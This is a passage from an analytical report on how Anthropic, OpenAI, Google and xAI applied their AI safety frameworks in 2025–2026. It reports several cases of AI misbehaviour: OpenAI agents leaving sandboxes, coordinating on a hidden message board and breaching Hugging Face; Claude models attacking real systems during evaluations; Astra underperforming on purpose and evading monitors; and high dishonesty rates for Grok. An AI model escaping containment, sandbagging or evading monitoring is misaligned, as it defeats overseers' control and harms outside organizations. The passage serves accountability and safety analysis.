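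According to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic pune frână lansării modelelor avansate de AI*, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on their successors.

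Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which he called substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay counts against Anthropic's own argument in February, since the company slowed down alone while its competitors were free to continue. It is also the best evidence that Anthropic was still willing to pause after removing its commitment to do so. However, removing the commitment changed who can hold the company to a pause. Amodei said Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, but if it falls short in January, its written policy will not necessarily require it to wait.

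## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: revised levels and disputed wording

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework as a "beta" in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy, and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. When one of OpenAI's models reached the company's highest danger threshold in 2026, OpenAI still had a written instruction to halt development at that threshold. By then, Anthropic had made its own promise to delay depend on what competitors did.

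### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a plan to rate each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, and both describe what a model can do without safeguards. A High ability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical ability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

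| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Before release | Risk with safeguards must be medium or lower | From High upwards, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
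| During development | Risk with safeguards must be high or lower | At High, security controls; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival is less careful | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Independent testing if OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | "Deprioritized" |

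OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is an odd description of medium, which had been the limit for releasing a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who later criticized Anthropic's version 3.0, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had also helped people think about how dangerous different models were. The loss of the release limit is more serious, because OpenAI now only has to judge its safeguards sufficient, rather than show that they bring a model down to a defined level.

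OpenAI had a good reason for part of this change. Under the beta framework, it would have measured the effect of safeguards by repeating the same tests on the protected model, an approach it later called flawed. A model may refuse every test question and still answer someone who has found a jailbreak. Examining each safeguard separately is better engineering, though it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic had accepted much the same tradeoff in October 2024.

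Version 2 made the Critical threshold easier to reach for cybersecurity and harder to reach for biological and chemical weapons. In the beta, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects." Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems," which makes the policy stricter. But OpenAI also removed one of the routes to Critical for biological and chemical weapons. A model that enabled anyone at all to make a known weapon was Critical under the beta, but under version 2 that ability alone makes it only High.

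For AI research, the beta's critical level covered a model that could do such research entirely on its own, for example by finding a way to double the efficiency of computing. Version 2's critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of four weeks implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Version 2 also moved the ability to survive and replicate without human help from the critical level to a list of "research categories", which have no thresholds.

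### Persuasion leaves the framework and partly returns

Under the beta, a model was critical in persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI warned that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling countries and interfering with democracy. In version 2, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

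OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its new criteria. A danger now qualifies for thresholds only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI added that many of the problems need a society-wide response. Mowshowitz replied in his review that this does not excuse the company from doing its part.

The criteria give OpenAI a reasonable case for excluding ordinary propaganda, which does its damage slowly and existed long before AI, but they do not obviously exclude the superhuman persuasion described in the beta. OpenAI could have kept that threshold and dropped the lower ones, or at least made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons.

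In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers, beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, about 13 months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its main policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said at publication that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

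### The competitor clause and the chief executive

OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Anthropic had added a similar footnote to its own policy six months earlier. To make such a change, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

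The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties the minimum to the rival's safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI's score is 9 when a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4, and to 2 if another company later released one with safeguards that score 1. The requirement not to add to the overall risk also offers less protection as other companies make the world more dangerous, because OpenAI's own contribution then looks smaller.

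OpenAI can also take rivals into account without announcing it. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in its statements about Astra, its first Critical model.

The panel only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the panel, although the board can reverse his decisions. This arrangement is weaker than the Navy's SUBSAFE system, in which a program manager alone cannot relax a submarine's safety requirements.

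*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) examines how much version 2 requires of OpenAI. It uses affordance theory, which describes how a thing's design makes some actions easier and others harder, to identify which actions the policy demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows. It also compares the risks the policy covers with a large catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. Coggins and colleagues found that the policy calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks, encourages it to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

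The paper's point about the chief executive is the most important, and the framework's text supports it. The point about coverage is less damaging, because OpenAI deliberately limited the framework to severe harm and has other policies for lesser risks. The paper's title is a little unfair, since OpenAI wrote that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before release. However, the chief executive decides whether those safeguards are sufficient while also running the company that wants to release the model.

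In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had presented version 2 differently, promising "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. Version 2 did add written reports on each model's abilities and safeguards, but it weakened OpenAI's commitment to outside audits.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI chose that classification as a precaution, and the argument that followed was about which safeguards it required.

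Version 2 includes a table that lists the danger at each threshold and the safeguards required. For High cybersecurity capability, "large-scale internal deployment" requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. In describing the danger, OpenAI warned that a model with this capability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, might get around the company's own monitoring and sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models.

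In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. She reports that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its GPT-5.3-Codex safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the required standard. According to Gallagher, OpenAI responded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI added that it had no robust way to test for that. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

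OpenAI's reading has some basis, because autonomy is part of the reason it gave for the requirement. But the requirement itself contains no condition about autonomy, and other passages support the critics. In its table of research categories, OpenAI wrote that a High ability in any tracked area should lead to a report on misalignment safeguards, though it called this a "potential response."

An appendix supports the critics more strongly. In it, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe from misalignment, and suggests supporting the claim with tests. On this reading, OpenAI could meet the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous, but uncertainty about the model's autonomy did not exempt the company. OpenAI's interpretation put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the model was autonomous, while the company said that no robust test existed.

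The critics' case also has a gap, because the disputed line concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI. A breach would therefore depend on how widely the company's own staff used the model, as well as on its release. However, a company's best coding model is an obvious candidate for such use.

At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy interpreted a launch constraint so narrowly that it could hardly stop a launch. OpenAI similarly kept the wording of its framework but interpreted it as requiring less. OpenAI published its interpretation, so others could dispute it, whereas Marshall's managers never told the program office about their constraint.

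No outside body could settle the argument before the release. Gallagher points out that new laws in California and New York require developers to follow their published frameworks but leave most of the checking to the companies. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and she puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion.

OpenAI accepted the High classification without proof, so Karnofsky's worry that strict rules push a company to deny its models' abilities does not fit this case. If there was any pressure, it affected how OpenAI interpreted the safeguards instead.

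### Astra and the instruction to halt

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company introduced stricter isolation, stronger protection of the model's weights and monitoring of all the work Astra did as an agent. It paused only those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

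Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra projects were still paused. It had also stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The two-week pause followed a July breach of another company, Hugging Face, by other OpenAI models, so it is not clear evidence that OpenAI was applying its rules for Critical models.

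OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence for the designation was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones, during which the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The beta's standard, which referred to all software projects, would have been far harder to meet, but both versions also count a model as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets by itself.

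Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not say it was applying this requirement, and it did not halt all work on Astra. Its best defence is that it only had to specify the safeguards, so the halt could be very short, and that it began listing stricter controls within a day of its first warning.

A stricter reading fits the purpose of the instruction better. The appendices to version 2 describe safeguards only for the High level. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had spent the previous weeks defining stronger security requirements and had "started implementing" them, while smaller-scale training went on. It therefore continued some development while it was still working out what a Critical model needed. In version 2 OpenAI had also promised extra safeguards for models it merely forecast to become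 Critical, which weakens the objection that it had not yet made the formal designation.

OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it announced no new version before designating Astra. It described the safeguards "required for critical capabilities" in the same post as the designation, four days after restarting its largest run, so it was setting the standard for a model it already had.

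OpenAI followed the general requirement to protect a Critical model during development, narrowly interpreted the instruction to halt, and left the text unchanged. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified this weakness in version 2, noting that OpenAI had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical abilities.

The beta contains an example that closely resembles Astra, in which OpenAI forecasts that a model will become critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training until safeguards can bring the risk down to high, and an outside audit confirms this before the model reaches the critical level. In 2026 the warning came from tests done "over the past few days", which left much less time to plan.

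### Whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had further layers of protection for requests the model didn't refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

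OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors. OpenAI emphasized that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. But if a model can hide its abilities, every other test result is harder to trust. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings on the day of the release.

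OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

The restrictions applied mainly to Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organizations but planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers would initially get its most advanced cyber abilities. Restricting access to trusted parties, which appeared even in the beta as a possible safeguard, is a sensible way to manage misuse, but it does less to address the danger of a model acting on its own.

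### Caution, and a promised rewrite

OpenAI's record also includes decisions that are hard to explain as drift. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that the model had reached that level, and it strengthened Astra's safeguards 25 days before it was sure the model was Critical. It had made similar preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology. Caution also took substantial computing power. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much as the work it monitored.

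The best example came after Astra's release. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. The decision fits Version 2 of the framework, which lists following instructions as one way to show that a model is safe from misalignment. OpenAI gave up a planned release after an unfavorable test result, whereas NASA's managers had repeatedly found reasons to fly.

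Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The company said it wanted to go beyond the current framework and bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release.

Neither of OpenAI's September statements on Astra mentions a finished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, and both still refer to the existing version. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a new version since. When Astra came out, the closest thing to a public standard for safeguards on a Critical model was OpenAI's own account of what it had done for Astra.

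## Google and xAI: when a rule is said not to apply

The disagreements at Google and xAI were over whether a rule covered a particular release, whereas OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards a rule required. In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, and at first pointed to its evaluation of an older model. In August 2025 xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the Grok models, released a coding model that did not meet an honesty limit xAI had published six days earlier. Both companies changed the text of their rules only after these releases.

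### Google's rule for updated models

Google's capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, requires a risk assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." Google explained that such a change might undermine its earlier argument that the risks were acceptable.

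Google looks for these changes with ordinary tests of abilities such as reasoning and coding. Because it does not repeat the full assessment for every update, it also sets "alert thresholds", which should give warning if a model could reach a critical level before the next assessment.

Two other passages give Google some leeway. It need not repeat a step if the previous assessment "is still appropriate." It also tries to test each model with extra tools and other aids so that the results cover systems it is likely to build from that model later, which could include a reasoning mode.

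### Seven days in February

On 12 February 2026 Google released "a major upgrade" to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for hard problems in science and engineering. Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that subscribers to its AI Ultra plan could use it immediately. According to Gallagher, the upgraded mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google DeepMind had covered that older model three months earlier in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

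The gap between the two scores probably overstates the upgrade's effect, because it compares a special reasoning mode with an ordinary model instead of with the previous Deep Think. Results on abstract puzzles are also weak evidence of whether a model can help build a weapon. But Google's rule refers to performance in general, and a jump of more than 50 points is hard to call immaterial.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests.

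Gallagher infers from this sequence that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on a new model from the start, and that users had access to an unannounced Google frontier model for seven days. The inference is plausible, since *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the Deep Think upgrade as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But two models can share a foundation without being the same model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls 3.1 Pro "the next iteration" in the Gemini 3 series, which does not establish which model Deep Think was using on 12 February.

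The answer determines whether Google's first statement was accurate, but it matters less to whether Google had to do an assessment. If Deep Think ran on a new frontier model, the rule for first releases applied. If it ran on an improved Gemini 3 Pro, the rule for updates applied, unless Google could show that its November assessment was still appropriate.

Google's second statement is therefore its better defence. The rule requires Google to carry out an assessment, and the additional evaluations may have been that assessment. But the statement, as Gallagher quotes it, does not specify what Google tested, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had checked for the dangers in its framework or only for more ordinary faults. If Google had relied on the November evaluation alone, it would have done what Boeing did when it kept an old hazard assessment for a more powerful MCAS.

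### A reason becomes a condition

Google published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026, about nine weeks after the Deep Think release. Version 3.0 had required a new assessment of every materially better model because the improvement could undermine Google's case for considering the risks acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now requires one only if an updated model is materially better and Google believes that the improvement "could materially undermine" that case.

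Suppose an update doubles a model's score on a reasoning test. Under version 3.0, that would call for a further assessment, though Google could reuse any steps that were still valid. Under version 3.1, Google can skip the further assessment if it concludes that the improvement does not affect its safety argument.

A sensible argument for this is that a model can become much better at puzzles without becoming any better at helping someone grow a virus, and that full assessments take up scarce experts' time. Google says it "may" run lighter versions of its danger tests to confirm that a model remains below the thresholds, but it does not commit to doing so. It could decide that an assessment is unnecessary without running any of the tests that might prove it wrong.

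Version 3.1 also allows Google to skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. That exemption probably would not have covered Deep Think, which Google offered to paying subscribers. The spokesperson's first answer fits the new condition better than the old rule, but there is no evidence that the dispute prompted the change.

Other parts of the framework became stricter. Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. One concerns misalignment, for which version 3.0 had only an exploratory approach with no criteria for accepting the risk. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, gave a favourable assessment of the new levels and a higher security standard for misuse risks, but found that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with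 limited accountability to anyone outside Google.

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google can take its competitors into account. Under both versions, it may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker protections are already public.

### xAI's limit on lying

Google's rule depends on what counts as "material", whereas xAI published a numerical threshold. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 covered only future models not yet in development, and the company promised an updated version within three months but took six (xAI, 2025). The *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August set xAI's criterion for deploying a system as a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025).

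MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. As xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains, testers first record the model's answer in a situation that gives it an incentive to lie. They then find out separately what it believes, and count the answer as a lie if those beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them.

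The rate is a share of all the questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief. If a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and lies on 480 of those, its official rate is 48 percent. That meets the limit, although the model lied on 60 percent of the questions where it had a consistent belief.

The limit was lenient. Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, scored 43 percent, so it could have become noticeably less honest and still passed. xAI included the test because it thought a tendency to deceive might make it easier to lose control of a model. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk." Even if that is right, anyone could use the limit to check whether xAI followed its own rules by comparing it with a published score.

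| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |
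| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | April 2026 | No result |

### The coding model

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. The company had already released the model quietly the week before its official launch, under the codename "sonic", according to xAI's launch post. It must therefore have been close to finishing the model, or had finished it, when it published the limit.

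According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. But in the card, xAI wrote only that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, and that the MASK results therefore "do not currently pose serious concerns." It did not mention the threshold, claim an exemption from it, or admit that the model had failed it.

The framework contained no exception for coding models. Its closing section did allow that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark. xAI gave the example of a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might release to trusted defenders. xAI did not invoke this clause for Grok Code Fast 1, which it offered through other companies' products and its own developer interface.

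xAI did have some grounds for discounting the score. It ran MASK without an agentic harness, the software that lets a model read files and run code, so the test did not resemble the model's intended use. Grok Code Fast 1 was also weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous ability that xAI measured. The company suggested that its safety training might have contributed to the high rate, by teaching the model to answer any request without a clearly prohibited purpose.

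But in the same card, xAI said it ran most of the usual safety tests because people could use the model for general chat. It then set aside the worst result because it expected few people to use the model that way. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts on its own. This is the stronger argument, because a coding agent that falsely reports a successful test can mislead the people supervising it. To justify an exemption, xAI needed evidence that the model was honest when writing code, and the card contains none.

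Grok 4 Fast, which Gallagher does not mention, is harder to excuse. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes it as nearly as good at reasoning as Grok 4, with an option to skip reasoning to save time. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's AI model catalogue, gives a dishonesty rate of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without. The framework did not specify which setting the limit applied to. If it applied to every setting customers could choose, xAI had exceeded the limit again within a month, this time with a model not built specifically for coding.

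### A score of 49 percent

In November, Grok 4.1 Thinking lied on 49 percent of questions, a figure Gallagher mislabels an "honesty rate". Both this model and the version that answers without reasoning first met the limit as written.

With a result this close to the limit, the underlying rate could still be 50 percent or higher. If the 1,000 questions were a random sample of situations that tempt a model to lie, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so the true rate could be from 46 to 52 percent. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit by nearly 22 points, far more than chance could explain.

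The score also does not show that xAI adjusted the model until it passed. Such adjustment would produce a result just under the limit, but ordinary training might too. Stronger evidence would be a record of earlier versions that had failed, or a long series of models scoring just below 50 percent.

The comparison with Grok 4 is more informative, because the rise from 43 to 49 percent is larger than chance would usually produce. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported it as a decline in honesty, while xAI wrote that training Grok 4.1 to be honest had reduced its lying. Both can be true if the model would have lied even more without that training, but xAI did not publish the comparison that would show this. Because the pass mark was set above Grok 4's score, it gave xAI no reason to explain why Grok 4.1 was worse.

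### The limit disappears

xAI revised the framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with California's new law. xAI (2025) kept the MASK limit and the clause about benefits outweighing risks, and did not add an exception for coding models. Whatever it had decided about Grok Code Fast 1, it did not write that decision into the rule.

xAI next reported a much lower dishonesty rate, 27 percent, in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). It measured this rate on "a modified version" of MASK and did not explain the modification. The card still lists Grok 4 at 43 percent, the same as on the original test. Either the changes did not affect Grok 4's score, or xAI compared scores from two different tests. xAI also reported no MASK score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test interferes with their instructions. xAI's rule did not specify what to do when a system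 could not take the test.

The edition that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits the MASK limit and the framework's other numerical limit, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI (2026) now promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, after considering risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence." It does not publish the numbers behind those tiers.

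The new edition is broader in other respects. xAI commits to fully assessing its frontier models at least once a year and to estimating how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be. Between full assessments, an updated model "may" prompt a smaller evaluation, which leaves xAI at least as much discretion as Google. Judging all the evidence together can also be better than relying on one test of doubtful relevance. Grok 4.20 had scored well under the limit, so xAI did not obviously need to remove the limit to release that model. But a future Grok could lie on 71.9 percent of the questions without exceeding any limit in the published framework.

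## AI agents leaving their test environments in 2026

The disputes at Google and xAI were about whether a rule applied to a release. In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on their own, crossed a plainer limit. They got out of test environments that their developers had meant to seal off from the internet, and some broke into other organizations' computers. Like hot gas at the shuttle's O-rings, an agent on the open internet should not have been there at all. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed this sequence:

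| Incident | When the company learned of it | How it first classified it | What it changed | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From January: Claude models break into outside systems in four separate cases during Anthropic's evaluations | 24 July (three cases) and August (the fourth) | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Live monitoring, stronger isolation, rules for testing partners | Mostly by 31 August |
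| 26 May: OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | Around the same day, when one team noticed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No stop disclosed |
| 26 June: OpenAI agents take over an internal software service | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | No need to stop the test; later, a security incident | Repaired the service and withdrew a shared login | 7 July |
| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | 20 July | Security incident | Shut down the main model involved, tightened isolation, widened monitoring | In stages, one type of work at a time |
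| September: an OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | September | Configuration error that the model exploited | Barred internet access during frontier training, fixed newly found flaws | 1 October |

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What OpenAI's staff knew before July

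The clearest early warnings came at OpenAI. According to its technical report of 26 August, agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal software service in mid-May. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, some had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw one agent using this improvised message board and others online without permission. OpenAI does not explain how seriously the team took this or whom it told.

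On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

This decision looks more like the acceptance of a known deviation than any other in the AI record. The staff had an official alert, correctly identified its source, and let the work continue. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. If they expected a model in a hacking test to behave like this, they had come to regard an escape as normal. But they may instead have misjudged how far the agents had got. The agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and responders discovered this only on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked the service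 offline.

This time OpenAI took the service down, closed the flaws it had found and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board. OpenAI had treated the episode as a software fault. It fixed that fault quickly, but the repair did not change the agents' readiness to look for another.

According to OpenAI, the message board's existence was "not apparent" in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But responders had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. This could have happened without anyone hiding anything, so it is a good example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

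OpenAI reviewed its training records after the breach and found that the main model involved had increasingly probed off-limits systems over one training run, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. This was a kind of drift in the model rather than the organization. Staff cannot have come to accept a trend they had not yet measured, so it is better evidence of poor monitoring than of normalization.

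OpenAI had been more careful on at least one other occasion. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. According to the post, earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. The company therefore knew that persistence made models harder to contain. It published the post on 20 July, the day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.

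The outside investigation does not establish what staff knew. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own handling of the warnings. Nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later, so the account of May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

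That account is unflattering enough to be fairly credible. OpenAI concedes that with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios reported more bluntly that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These could take months and would examine whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

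### Anthropic finds out late

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model doing a hacking exercise had reached the real internet through a misconfigured test environment and got into a real organization's systems. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified the organizations on 27 July, and the two it was able to reach had not noticed anything.

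In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

People at Anthropic could have learned to accept these breaches only if they saw them at the time. The company says that neither it nor its testing partner knew about the misconfiguration before July, but that does not rule out that someone noticed something odd and let it go. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic in August whether this had happened and whether anyone had been responsible for checking the network logs. In September he wrote that the company had not answered.

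Anthropic judged the incidents more severely as it learned more. In July it called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its security and its models. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. NASA, by contrast, had come to take foam loss less seriously, treating it first as an anomaly and later as a maintenance issue.

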